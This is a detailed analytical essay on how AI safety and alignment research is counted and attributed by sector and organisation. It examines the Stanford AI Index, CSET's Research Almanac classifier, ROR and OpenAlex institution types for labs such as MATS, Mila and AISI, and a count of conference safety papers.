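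Most of the missing information probably exists, since it seems unlikely that two-fifths of AI publications have authors with no identifiable organisation. Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, and for this list it verifies and standardises the organisations. Of the 300 publications from 2021 to 2023, only two had authors whose sector remained unknown. Highly cited papers are easier to check than obscure ones, however, and a team can't read 100,000 papers by hand.

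The list of 100 uses different categories and has none for nonprofits, which makes their work harder to identify. For 2023, it has 42 publications from academia alone, 7 from industry alone and 25 from the two together. Another 24 are "mixed", which covers every other combination of sectors, such as academia with a nonprofit, and 2 are "other". Industry's share depends on which categories a reader counts, since companies wrote 7 publications alone but contributed to at least 32.

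Preprints are an obvious source of unknown affiliations, but not the only one. The 39.3% of publications classed as unknown in 2024 amounts to about 101,000. The Index counts about 62,500 AI publications in repositories that year, so even if none of those had a known country, tens of thousands of the unknown publications must have appeared in journals, at conferences or in books.

### Why the ranges may be too narrow

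The true ranges for sectors are probably wider than the table suggests, because some authors have a country in OpenAlex but no institution, and so no sector. The AI Index takes countries from a field that can be filled whether or not an institution is listed, according to *Authorship object*, OpenAlex's technical guide to its author data. The unknown share is therefore likely to be at least as high for sectors as for countries.

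Papers where the sector is known for only some authors add to the problem. If one university author is enough to classify a paper as academic, an unmatched nonprofit co-author goes uncounted without increasing the unknown share.

The OECD found a larger gap in the same database. Its *OpenAlex Methodological note* reports that only about 51% of AI publications in OpenAlex have information on authors' institutions. This figure is not a direct check on the AI Index, because the OECD selects AI papers by a different method and its figure is not for 2024 alone. But if the sector were unknown for 49% of publications in 2024, the possible range for academia would widen to 35–84%, and the range for nonprofits to 2–51%.

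The OECD also offers a fractional count by author alongside the whole one, but that does nothing for authors whose institution is missing.

### Possible causes

Stanford HAI describes the unknown share's rise to 39.3% as a spike that "likely reflects changes in metadata coverage", but it does not explain the new sector shares. The OECD's *OpenAlex Methodological note* similarly attributes a drop in OpenAlex's data for 2024 to changes in data processing and availability, which it describes as mostly temporary.

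Missing metadata is a convincing explanation for the unknown share, but it cannot explain the sector shares by itself. If missing affiliations were the only change, the number of identified publications would have fallen or stayed flat in every sector. Under the same simplifications as before, identified academic publications fell from about 164,000 in 2023 to 107,000 in 2024, but identified government publications rose from about 9,400 to 19,500, and nonprofit ones from about 3,300 to 7,300.

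Something else must have changed, and any account of what it was is inference. There are at least three plausible candidates:

- **A different version of OpenAlex.** The 2026 edition appeared five months after OpenAlex switched to Walden and lost many affiliations. Stanford HAI does not give the date of its data, so it is unclear whether the switch affected the figures.
- **A different assignment of types to sectors.** If the team had moved hospitals or national laboratories out of academia, the academic share would have fallen in every year. This would fit the chart's lower axis.
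- **Parent organisations.** OpenAlex records which larger bodies an institution belongs to. If the new analysis counted those bodies as well, a university laboratory with a government parent would count for both sectors, and government's share would rise without any new papers.

The third explanation would fit the jump in China's government share especially well, but no direct evidence supports it. Stanford HAI could settle most of the question by publishing the date of its OpenAlex data and which institution types it counts in each sector.

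The nonprofit figure would be of little use for studying alignment research even if it were accurate. It covers about 7,300 publications across all of AI, including those from any large scientific institute that OpenAlex classifies as a nonprofit. If OpenAlex identified another 500 papers from alignment nonprofits for 2024, the published nonprofit share would rise only from 4.6% to 4.9%.

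## CSET's Research Almanac: counting AI safety papers by organisation

The data team at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, maintains the *Research Almanac*, a website that gives totals, growth rates and leading organisations for AI safety and other topics. The Almanac is part of CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. Its safety page gives no sector shares. The page's lists of leading organisations include no alignment nonprofit or safety institute, even though a count limited to AI safety should show alignment organisations more clearly than a count of all AI research, where 500 extra papers barely change the nonprofit share.

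### The Merged Academic Corpus

The Almanac's figures come from CSET's Merged Academic Corpus, a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the corpus lists five sources: OpenAlex, arXiv, Semantic Scholar, The Lens and Papers with Code. Licences on some of this data prevent CSET from releasing the corpus, so outsiders cannot check its record for a particular paper, although they can do so in OpenAlex.

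The same paper often appears in several sources. CSET's software treats two records as one article if, for example, they share a title and an abstract, or a title and a year. It then combines the authors and affiliations from all the copies. This should help some alignment papers, because a conference version may supply an affiliation that the arXiv version lacks. A paper that exists only on arXiv has no other version to fill the gap. CSET has the full text of arXiv papers, but it relies on its sources to extract the affiliations.

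CSET runs the original affiliation text through its own matching software, which links an organisation to its ROR record if it has one. Unlike OpenAlex, the corpus can include organisations that have no ROR record. CSET takes its four organisation types (education, company, nonprofit and government) from ROR, so any organisation without a record has an unknown type. A new alignment nonprofit with no ROR record can therefore be credited with its papers but not counted as a nonprofit.

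The corpus records affiliations separately for each article, so if a researcher moves from Georgetown to Oxford, their earlier papers still count for Georgetown. If no source gives an affiliation for an author, CSET records no organisation. A training fellow who lists no affiliation should therefore not count for their previous university, though they may in the AI Index.

### How CSET identifies AI safety articles

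CSET counts an article as AI safety research only if one model classifies it as being about AI and a second classifies it as being about AI safety. CSET runs these models only on articles with an English title or abstract.

The second model predicts how people applying a written definition would classify a paper. The Emerging Technology Observatory defines AI safety research as work that helps AI systems do their intended jobs in real use while causing as little harm as possible. The definition covers alignment with human values and intentions, monitoring and control, robustness to unusual or malicious inputs, explainability, unwanted bias, testing, and user training.

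The definition leaves out several kinds of writing common in alignment, including research agendas, studies of the field itself and theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. Papers that mainly reframe a problem and most public policy research are less likely to count. When an article's relevance is unclear, the annotators assume it does not count.

The Singapore Consensus is not AI safety research under these rules because it is a research agenda, and Jha and colleagues' paper on the competing senses of "alignment" is a doubtful case. The model might still classify both as AI safety research, since it uses signals such as keywords. But the rules probably disadvantage independent researchers and small nonprofits more than they do companies, because conceptual work doesn't require large computers.

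CSET built the model in four steps:

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might concern safety and marked each as relevant or not. Other researchers marked 256 of them again, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.
2. CSET added 15,000 AI articles that nobody had labelled, and divided the whole collection into sets for development, validation and training.
3. The team wrote 83 labelling rules and kept only rules with at least 74% precision on the development set. Most look for keywords, other text patterns or publication dates. Another 14 depend on which group of similar articles a paper falls into.
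4. The rules' combined votes gave every training article a provisional label. CSET then trained a classifier on those labels and compared its output with the human labels in the validation set.

This technique, called weak supervision, uses many rough labels instead of a few careful ones. The final classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%, so about 27 of every 100 articles it labelled as safety research were on other topics, and it missed about 20 of every 100 safety articles.

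These errors partly cancel out in a total. If the rates held across the whole corpus, the true number of safety articles would be about 8% below the published one (0.731 ÷ 0.798 = 0.916). However, judging by the scores, about 31% of the validation articles concerned safety, compared with 2 or 3% of all AI research. Precision tends to fall when the target is rarer, but the irrelevant articles in the sample were probably harder to reject than typical ones, so precision in actual use could be higher or lower than 73%.

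A more basic limit is that human readers using the same written definition agree on 75% of articles, so no classifier could settle the field's boundary.

### Why small alignment organisations are hard to see

CSET deliberately defined the field broadly. Semafor noted this in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, a news report on the first results, and also said that OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) lists some prominent clusters of safety papers, on subjects that include data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. Large university departments publish heavily on all of these subjects.

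The latest data cover 2019 to 2024 and imply a total of about 56,000 safety articles. An alignment nonprofit that published 40 of them, or nearly seven a year, would have a 0.07% share. Twenty such nonprofits with no joint papers would have 1.4%. At the classifier's measured precision, about 15,000 of the 56,000 articles would not be about safety, which is nearly 19 times the combined output of the twenty nonprofits.

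A narrower definition of safety research gives much lower counts for companies. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted only technical research on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by hand and checked arXiv for papers whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, or about 31 a year across the three companies. The Almanac's count for Google alone is about 60 a year.

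The definition is only part of the reason for this gap. The Almanac credits Google with any article that has a Google author, whereas the hand count included an arXiv paper only if its first author was a company researcher. Delaney and colleagues also left out the parts of Google that were separate from DeepMind before their 2023 merger. Even so, a nonprofit's 40 papers would look substantial beside 80 from three leading companies, but would make up less than 0.1% of 56,000.

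### Who gets the credit

The Emerging Technology Observatory explains that the Almanac uses whole counting for countries and organisations. Articles without affiliations count towards the overall total but can be missing from the country and organisation figures.

The hypothetical paper described earlier had a first author on a training programme, two authors at one university and one at a company. The Almanac would count it as one full article for the university and one for the company. It could also count one for the programme, even without a ROR record, if the first author named the programme as an affiliation and CSET's software recognised the name.

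| Affiliation on the paper | In the total? | Credit for an organisation? | Organisation type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit lab with a ROR record | Yes | Yes | Nonprofit, if ROR lists it as one |
| Nonprofit lab without a ROR record | Yes | Yes, if the software recognises it | Unknown |
| Safety institute with a ROR record | Yes | Yes | Government, if ROR lists it as such |
| No affiliation | Yes | No | None |

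If a safety institute belongs to a larger department, its articles could end up under two entries, because some authors may name the institute and others the department, and CSET does not link organisations to their parents. Safety institutes are also too new to have published during most of the period from 2019 to 2024.

A paper written by an independent researcher alone counts towards the field's total but not towards any organisation's. If they write with a university colleague, the university gets credit for the whole article. An author who lists their affiliation as "Independent" should be assigned no organisation, although the documentation does not cover this case.

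The rankings favour companies. The Almanac lists the top ten organisations of any kind and, separately, the top ten companies, so a company can appear with 76 articles while a nonprofit or government body needs 326. A third list for nonprofits would show which ones publish the most, even if their article counts were small.

### What the Almanac has found

The Emerging Technology Observatory's first analysis, in April 2024, estimated that researchers had released about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Annual output grew by 315% over the period. The Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* (April 2025) covered 2018 to 2023 and found about 45,000 articles, still about 2% of the total. CSET moved the period forward again in 2026.

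| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (implied) |
| Share of AI research | 2% | 2% | about 3% (implied) |
| Articles with a US author | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Articles with a Chinese author | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Top-cited articles with a US author | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Top-cited articles with a Chinese author | 20% | 18% | 16% |

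The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page now lists 11,829 articles with a US author and gives the US share as 21%, which implies a total of about 56,000. The Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of English-language AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, so safety accounts for about 2.8%. Safety's share has therefore probably risen a little, though these estimates rely on rounded figures.

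These are the leading organisations and companies for 2019 to 2024:

| Rank | All organisations | Articles | Companies | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | Google | 363 |
| 2 | Tsinghua University | 588 | Microsoft | 326 |
| 3 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | IBM | 241 |
| 4 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | Amazon | 194 |
| 5 | Stanford University | 445 | Tencent | 162 |
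| 6 | University of California, Berkeley | 412 | Alibaba Group | 125 |
| 7 | Google | 363 | Meta | 124 |
| 8 | Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | Robert Bosch | 93 |
| 9 | Technical University of Munich | 340 | Nvidia | 83 |
| 10 | Microsoft | 326 | Baidu | 76 |

The only state research body listed is the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a large network of institutes across many sciences. It is also among the ten organisations with the most top-cited articles, where the others are universities, Google and Microsoft. The tenth organisation has only 73 such articles, but no nonprofit lab has enough to make the top ten.

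The absence of nonprofits from the list is weak evidence about how much they contribute. The ten leading organisations have 4,424 credits between them, so they appear on at most about 8% of the articles. The rest, at least nine-tenths, come from organisations that the Almanac does not list or from authors with no known organisation. Bosch, an engineering company that few people would associate with alignment, ranks eighth among companies, while Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear.

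### The 2025 changes to affiliations

CSET rebuilt its affiliation data in October 2025, between the second and third sets of results. Previously, it had taken most of this data directly from its sources. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that the new matching software added more than 3 million links to organisations and 3.5 million to countries. Some publication counts fell because the software also corrected wrong links.

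At the same time, CSET removed Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of the corpus's publications. It found that the loss was spread fairly evenly across regions and fields and had no notable effect on overall figures. That check covered publications, but Web of Science may also have supplied affiliations for articles that remain in the corpus through other sources.

CSET gives no separate figure for the effect on AI safety, but the results suggest that it was large. In the April 2025 update, about 13,500 articles (30% of about 45,000) had a US author. The latest US count is 11,829. It should have risen, because the newer period replaces 2018 with 2024, and US output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019.

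The rankings also changed too much for two periods that share five of their six years. Google fell from first in April 2025 to seventh now, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rose from outside the top ten to third. Google may have fallen because the new software treats parts of the company as separate organisations. CSET warns that it does not group names such as "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" under Google, but it has not said whether this affected the ranking.

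Many safety articles probably still have no known country. The ten leading countries have 31,796 credits in total, so even if no article were credited to more than one of them, they would account for only about 57% of safety articles. Covering the rest would take at least 25 more countries with as many safety articles as Japan, which ranks tenth. Some of the remaining articles must come from places such as South Korea and Spain, but such a large gap is hard to explain without many missing affiliations. In the AI Index, 39% of publications from 2024 had no known country.

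OpenAlex, one of the corpus's sources, lost many affiliations in November 2025. Whether those losses reached the 2026 Almanac is unclear.

### How much the corpus can miss

CSET's figures for individual companies give some idea of how badly an alignment organisation can fare. Until May 2026, CSET ran the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, which covered hundreds of companies. According to the tracker's *Documentation*, CSET linked articles to companies through the affiliations authors stated, and gave each company full credit.

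The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic* page, in a version that predates the new matching software, listed nine AI articles by the company up to 2024, four of them on safety. That count of four is very hard to reconcile with the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues found under a much narrower definition, unless Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote nearly all of them. After the rebuild, the Observatory's *OpenAI* page listed 166 AI articles from 2015 to 2025, 20 of them on safety.

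Anthropic's figure is most likely low because of where its work appears. Papers on a company's own website may never enter the corpus, and arXiv papers often enter it without affiliations. The count would probably miss a similar proportion of the work of a nonprofit lab that publishes in the same way, and an analyst who had never heard of the lab would have no reason to suspect an error.

Outsiders can build the sector count that the Almanac lacks. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Emerging Technology Overlay, a free dataset, describes monthly files that identify the OpenAlex works that CSET's model classifies as AI safety. An analyst could combine these labels with OpenAlex's institution types, then search the original affiliation text for alignment organisations that have no ROR record. The count would still be affected by affiliations missing from OpenAlex.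 Because CSET defines AI safety broadly, someone would also have to separate the alignment papers from those on gender bias and data poisoning.

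## How nonprofit labs and government safety institutes are labelled

An analyst who combined CSET's safety labels with OpenAlex's institution types would depend on the type ROR gives each organisation. This type is easy to predict for most alignment organisations, but harder for those that have changed legal form, belong to a larger body or share staff with a university.

The company, nonprofit and government types in ROR's *Data structure* are based on legal form. The "facility" type is based on what an organisation does, so a nonprofit laboratory could fit two types. According to an older version of *Data structure*, curators use their judgement to choose a type, and most organisations have only one.

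### Eleven organisations

The last column of this table gives the sector that ROR's definitions imply. That sector applies only if the organisation has a ROR record and the database matches the affiliation to it.

| Organisation | Legal form | ROR type | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Unconfirmed | Nonprofit |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Unconfirmed | Nonprofit |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Unconfirmed | Nonprofit |
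| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit | Unconfirmed | Nonprofit |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | US charity | Unconfirmed | Nonprofit |
| Allen Institute for AI | US charity | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Mila | Nonprofit with close university ties | Has a record, type unconfirmed | Nonprofit, unless ROR treats it as a facility or as education |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Part of a government department | Unconfirmed | Government |
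| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of a federal agency | Unconfirmed | Government |
| OpenAI | For-profit company, partly controlled by a nonprofit | Has a record, probably "company" | Industry |
| Anthropic | For-profit public benefit corporation | Unconfirmed | Industry |

An organisation marked "unconfirmed" may still have a ROR record, so an analyst should look up each name, which is free, before assuming either way. The first four organisations are listed as nonprofits based on their own descriptions. The reference site Longterm Wiki gives MIRI's legal form as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the US tax category for charities.

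The Allen Institute, a general AI lab, is the only one of the eleven with a confirmed type. DataCite's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence* page shows its ROR identifier and the label "Nonprofit". The Curtin Open Knowledge Initiative (COKI), which tracks open access to research, publishes statistics for OpenAI and Mila under their ROR identifiers, so both have ROR records. OpenAI's type is probably "company", because COKI lists it as "OpenAI (United States)" and ROR often adds a country to company names.

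Paper counts can be unreliable even for organizations that have a record. DataCite lists 17 works for the Allen Institute, while COKI's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence* page lists 670 under the same name. COKI's figures for the institute start in 2001, although Paul Allen founded it in 2014. COKI's *OpenAI (United States)* publication statistics start in 2000, fifteen years before OpenAI existed. Some of these early papers presumably have the wrong date or belong to someone else.

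### Who can get a record

Under ROR's *Requesting registry updates*, an organisation can qualify for a record without being a legal entity, but it should be lasting, include more than one person and have some independence from any larger body it belongs to. A young nonprofit lab that starts as a project of an existing charity, which handles its money and employs its staff, can therefore have its own record if it operates as an organisation in its own right. ROR normally excludes anything that is only a project or initiative.

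ROR curators look for evidence that several people have named the organisation in several reputable research outlets. A new lab therefore usually has to publish before it can get a record, and a database that relies on ROR cannot match the lab's first papers to it when they appear. OpenAlex could match them later, but statistics compiled before then would omit them. The delay is probably longest for labs that rarely publish in journals or at conferences.

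Anyone can ask ROR to add an organisation, even one they have no connection with, and an approved record usually appears within four to six weeks. ROR's *General questions* reports about 1,000 individual requests a month. A researcher planning to count alignment papers could request the missing records first, although this would not help with organisations that ROR considers out of scope.

ROR typically excludes internal units of companies, so a company's alignment team would have no record of its own. Its papers count as industry research, which is reasonable, but neither the organization type nor the ROR identifier distinguishes them from the company's other work.

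### When an organisation changes its legal form

OpenAI is a good counterexample to OpenAlex's claim that "an organization's kind already exists crisply in the real world", which OpenAlex gives as its reason for not deciding what an institution is. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and moved in 2019 to a capped-profit company, which limits investors' returns, under the nonprofit's control. Wikipedia now describes a for-profit public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation partially controls. A public benefit corporation is legally committed to a public purpose but can still make profits for its shareholders.

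ROR does not date the types it assigns to organisations. When an organisation changes its name, ROR edits the existing record and keeps the old name on it. ROR's guidance does not cover a change of legal form, but the obvious approach would be to edit the type on the same record. OpenAlex, which also gives each institution one undated type, would then apply the new type to everything the organisation had published. OpenAI's papers from 2016 to 2018 would count as industry research, even though OpenAI was a nonprofit when it published them.

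How OpenAI is classified hardly matters for statistics on AI research as a whole, since COKI attributes only 154 publications to it up to 2024. In a count limited to alignment research, one nonprofit's conversion to a company could matter a lot. Suppose universities publish 120 alignment papers a year, companies 50 and nonprofits 30, and one nonprofit that publishes 10 of those papers becomes a company. After ROR changes the organization's type, industry's share rises from 25% to 30% in every past year, and the nonprofit share falls from 15% to 10%.

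Someone who compared the old edition of such a chart with the new one would see a sudden shift towards industry. Taking every year from the new edition is normally safer, but here it would hide the conversion, because the lab would appear to have always been a company. If nobody asks ROR to change the lab's type, the company's new papers are still wrongly counted as nonprofit work.

An analyst can avoid both errors with a dated list that classes OpenAI as a nonprofit through 2018 and as a company from 2019. Papers published around the time of the change would still be hard to classify, since authors often finish the work months before it appears.

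A dated list still works only if the name on a paper identifies a single legal entity. OpenAI researchers usually give their affiliation as just "OpenAI", whichever entity employs them. OpenAI Inc, the original nonprofit, filed a US tax return for exempt organisations for 2023, reporting gross receipts of about $5.4 million. Someone who found only that return could conclude that OpenAI was still a nonprofit, which would be correct for OpenAI Inc but misleading for the whole group, which by then included a large commercial business.

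Legal terms can also lead to misclassification. COKI's *Open Data Institute* page describes the London-based institute as a "non-profit private company limited by guarantee", a British legal form that has no shareholders and is used by many charities. An analyst who searched a company register might count such an organisation as industry. ROR, however, reserves its "company" type for organisations that seek a profit. An analyst might also count Anthropic, a for-profit company, as a nonprofit, because its legal form, "public benefit corporation", may sound like a kind of charity.

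### Institutes inside a ministry or agency

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It clearly meets ROR's definition of a government organisation. It is less clear whether its papers count towards the institute's total, the department's or no organisation's.

| What the authors print | What has a ROR record | Credit goes to | Sector |
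|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | The institute | The institute | Government |
| The institute and the department | Only the department | The department | Government |
| Only the institute | Only the department | Probably nobody | None |

As the table shows, crediting the institute's papers to its parent department does not change the government share, but it removes the institute from any ranking of organisations. The department's total would be a poor substitute for the institute's, because it could include research on other areas of science and technology.

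The problem in the bottom row is more serious because those papers have no sector at all. The software may not identify an institute's parent organization if the authors don't name it. ROR is more willing to give an institute its own record if authors often name it without the parent. Staff who print only the institute's name may therefore help it get a record, but their papers may go unmatched until the record exists.

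CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the US Department of Commerce. NIST publishes on many kinds of measurement and technology, so its total number of papers would reveal little about CAISI. CAISI's sector could also be uncertain, because NIST runs laboratories and ROR could reasonably treat it as a facility. If CAISI's papers matched only NIST, and an analyst placed facilities under "other", CAISI would be in a different sector from the British institute even though the two do similar work.

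The British institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and CAISI was previously the US AI Safety Institute. A ROR record can list both old and new names, so an institute with a record should still be credited with its earlier papers. An analyst searching the affiliation text would need to include both names and be careful with the abbreviation "AISI", which the British, American and Japanese institutes have all used.

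### Nonprofits tied to a university

Many research institutes have close ties to a university without being departments of it. ROR can classify such institutes in very different ways, as its records for three American examples show. None of the three is an alignment organisation, but an alignment centre at a university could have any of these arrangements.

| Institute | ROR type | Relationship in ROR |
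|---|---|---|
| International Computer Science Institute | Nonprofit | Related to the University of California, Berkeley |
| Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning | Facility | Related to the University of Texas at Austin |
| McGovern Institute for Brain Research | Facility and funder | Child of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |

A paper that names only the *International Computer Science Institute* would be classified as nonprofit work under the institute's ROR record. Berkeley would get no credit even if an analyst included parent organisations, because ROR lists the university as "related" rather than as a parent. If a paper named only the *Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning*, ROR's record would classify it as work from a facility. Stanford HAI does not explain which sector facilities belong to, and CSET's four types do not include them.

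The McGovern Institute is the only one of the three with a parent institution, so its paper would count as academic if the analyst used OpenAlex's lineage field and as facility work otherwise. ROR's *McGovern Institute for Brain Research* record lists it as both a facility and a funder. OpenAlex allows only one type per institution and has no "funder" type, so it uses "facility". OpenAlex does not explain how it would choose a type for an institute that ROR listed as both a nonprofit and a facility.

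Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, is the most important case among the eleven organisations because of its size. COKI's *Mila* page lists about 1,100 publications from 2008 to 2024, and in 2022 the institute had about 1,000 students and researchers and 100 faculty members. Many of them also belong to a university, such as the Université de Montréal or McGill. The choice to count Mila's work as nonprofit, academic or facility would therefore affect the statistics more than the Allen Institute's entire output.

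Papers from university groups without this kind of independence count for the university, because ROR excludes departments. It does so partly because universities often open, merge and close them. If a few professors start an alignment group within a computer science department, the university is credited with its papers even if a charity pays for the whole group and its members work only on alignment.

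### Authors with two affiliations

An author's two affiliations cause little trouble when both organisations have records. When one does not, the other can receive all the credit.

A paper might have two authors, a professor who lists both a university and a nonprofit lab, and a researcher who works only at the lab. Fractional counting by author gives each of them half of the credit. The professor's half is split equally between the two organisations, so the university receives a quarter of the credit and the lab three quarters.

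If the lab has no ROR record, OpenAlex matches the professor only to the university, and the professor's half of the paper counts entirely as academic. The second author has no matched institution. If the analyst then drops unresolved authors and rescales the rest, academia's share of the paper rises from 25% to 100%.

Whole counting is less sensitive to a missing record, because the university gets one paper whether or not the lab's record is present. The lab also gets one paper if its record is present, but none if it is missing.

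A check for papers with no affiliation would miss this problem, because the professor still has a matched institution. An analyst needs to compare the number of organisations named in each author's original affiliation text with the number the software matched, which is much slower than counting blank fields.

Splitting the professor's half equally is a guess, because affiliations show where people hold positions but not how they divide their time. The professor might spend one day a week at the lab, or might have done all the work for this paper there.

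### Why sector totals reveal little about safety work

Even if all eleven organisations were labelled correctly, the sector totals would not be useful measures of alignment research. The Allen Institute produced 670 publications from 2014 to 2024, or about 61 a year. Twice that rate would still be less than 2% of the AI Index's roughly 7,300 nonprofit publications in 2024, and most alignment labs are much smaller.

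Safety research is similarly hard to see in the government category. If AISI published 100 papers a year, they would make up about 0.5% of the roughly 19,500 government publications in 2024. Closing the institute would reduce government's share of AI research by less than a tenth of a percentage point, a change too small to see on the chart.

Differences between countries also make the totals harder to interpret. The Max Planck Society and CNRS both do basic research, but OpenAlex classes the first as a nonprofit and the second as a government body. Similar research may count as nonprofit work in Germany and government work in France because the two countries organise science differently. A high nonprofit share is not evidence that a country has many independent labs or that those labs work on alignment.

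### Legal form and the alternatives

Legal form is a practical basis for assigning sectors because it appears in public documents such as tax returns and company registers, it rarely changes, and two people who check the same organisation should usually agree on it. ROR relies on public information that others can easily verify. The people it consulted did not agree that organisations should control their own records, and its curators make the final decision, so a company can't simply choose to be labelled a charity.

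The main objection to labelling organisations by legal form is that it often doesn't show readers worried about corporate influence whether an AI company could have affected the research. A nonprofit might depend on a company's donations or on access to its unreleased models. A small for-profit company might have no ties to any major developer, yet it would be placed in the same sector as OpenAI and Google.

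An analyst could sort organisations by their main source of funding instead. Innovations of the World, a promotional website, describes Mila as mainly funded by the governments of Quebec and Canada, so Mila would move to the government sector. But so would many public universities, and the academic category would lose much of its meaning. Funding also changes from year to year, often comes from several sources and is not always disclosed.

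Independence from AI developers is closer to what readers of a safety evaluation need to know. Classifying by independence could put a government institute, a nonprofit and a university group in one category if none had ties to a developer. But independence depends on people and projects as much as on organisations. One professor may work part-time for Google while a colleague in the same department has no such connection. The same lab might study one model under a contract with its developer and another without any contact. An analyst would have to check each paper, and authors do not always disclose these ties.

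Only an organisation's mission separates an alignment lab from the Max Planck Society. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* roughly sorts by mission, using a prepared list of safety organisations. Mission statements alone are weak evidence that an organisation works mainly on safety. The Allen Institute aims to serve the common good, AISI calls itself "mission-driven", and AI companies describe their goals in similarly public-spirited terms. Whoever compiles the list still has to judge which organisations belong on it, and should publish it so that others can challenge it.

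Legal form is probably still the best basis for assigning a sector, as long as the analyst dates each label. The other criteria work better as additional fields. One could record whether an organisation works mainly on AI safety, and another whether a paper's authors had employment, money or special access from an AI developer. MIRI would remain a nonprofit and AISI a government body, but an analyst could also count them together as specialist safety organisations. Compiling the list of organisations would be fairly quick. Checking authors' ties to developers would take far longer, and many papers would have to be marked "unknown".

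## Training fellows and independent researchers in a count of conference papers

The 2026 count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine-learning conferences, uses a list of specialist safety organisations. The list makes it possible to credit training programmes such as MATS, which are easy to miss in a count by institution type. Independent researchers are harder to credit because no list of organisations can include them.

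### From 55,794 papers to about 600

The compilers gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the title and abstract of every paper that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. The model sorted these 55,794 papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The annual number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, when they made up 8.3% of accepted papers.

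The safety class excludes some work that CSET includes, such as papers on unwanted bias. Its largest subdomain is interpretability, the study of how models work internally, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training. Robustness to malicious inputs has 298 papers, while control, which AISI's fund counts as part of alignment research, has 9.

Because safety papers are rare, even a low error rate could distort the total. If the model had wrongly labelled 1% of the other papers as safety, it would have added about 530 papers, nearly a quarter of the total. The model labelled only 0.3% of the 2019 papers as safety, so its false positive rate for that year can't have been much higher. The rate could be higher for recent papers, since many more of them study language models and fall near the boundary of the safety class. The compilers have published the model's reasoning for each safety paper,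 so anyone can check a sample.

The compilers searched the first pages and acknowledgements of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text they could retrieve. About 600 of these papers, or 26%, had a verified link to a listed organisation or funder.

A paper can count as linked even if none of its authors worked for a safety organisation. For example, a paper written entirely by university researchers counts if they thank Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, for a grant. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The list of organisations also includes AI companies, so the 600 papers are not a count of nonprofit research.

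### How the counting rule changes the ranking

By primary attribution, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Companies have much higher counts if any affiliation is enough for a paper to count, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

Google DeepMind is therefore not the primary organisation on 65 of its 107 papers. The same must be true of at least 32 of OpenAI's papers and 9 of Anthropic's, since neither company can be the primary organisation on more than 42. Some of these papers probably come from university groups with one company co-author, and others from training programmes whose mentors work at companies.

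The two rankings differ partly because the standard for primary attribution is stricter for companies than for fellowships, which need only be acknowledged in the paper. The compilers say they deliberately applied a laxer standard to non-corporate organisations. Some papers were attributed to Mila because its members had co-authored or mentored them, which would not have been enough for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

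The stricter rule could change the ranking because the gaps at the top are small. Google DeepMind would overtake both MATS and Mila if seven of MATS's papers and five of Mila's failed the rule. "MATS publishes more safety papers than any company" would be a poor summary of these results.

Both rankings also cover only a small part of the field. MATS is the primary organisation on about 2% of the safety papers with full text, and Google DeepMind appears on less than 5%.

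### Whose work is a fellow's paper?

MATS describes itself as an educational research nonprofit. Its autumn 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks and offered each fellow a $5,000 monthly stipend, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The mentors came from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research. For the summer 2026 programme, MATS also listed mentors from AISI, METR and RAND.

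Mentors who become co-authors usually list their employer as their affiliation. Whole counting can therefore credit a paper from a MATS project to a company or a government institute. If the fellow is also a graduate student, their university may get credit too. MATS, the nonprofit that brought them together, gets credit only if an author lists it as an affiliation.

There is a good case for attributing a fellow's paper to MATS. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, fellows normally work 40 hours a week on their research and should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. Many mentors will give more time than that, but the fellow still does most of the work, and the programme pays for much of it.

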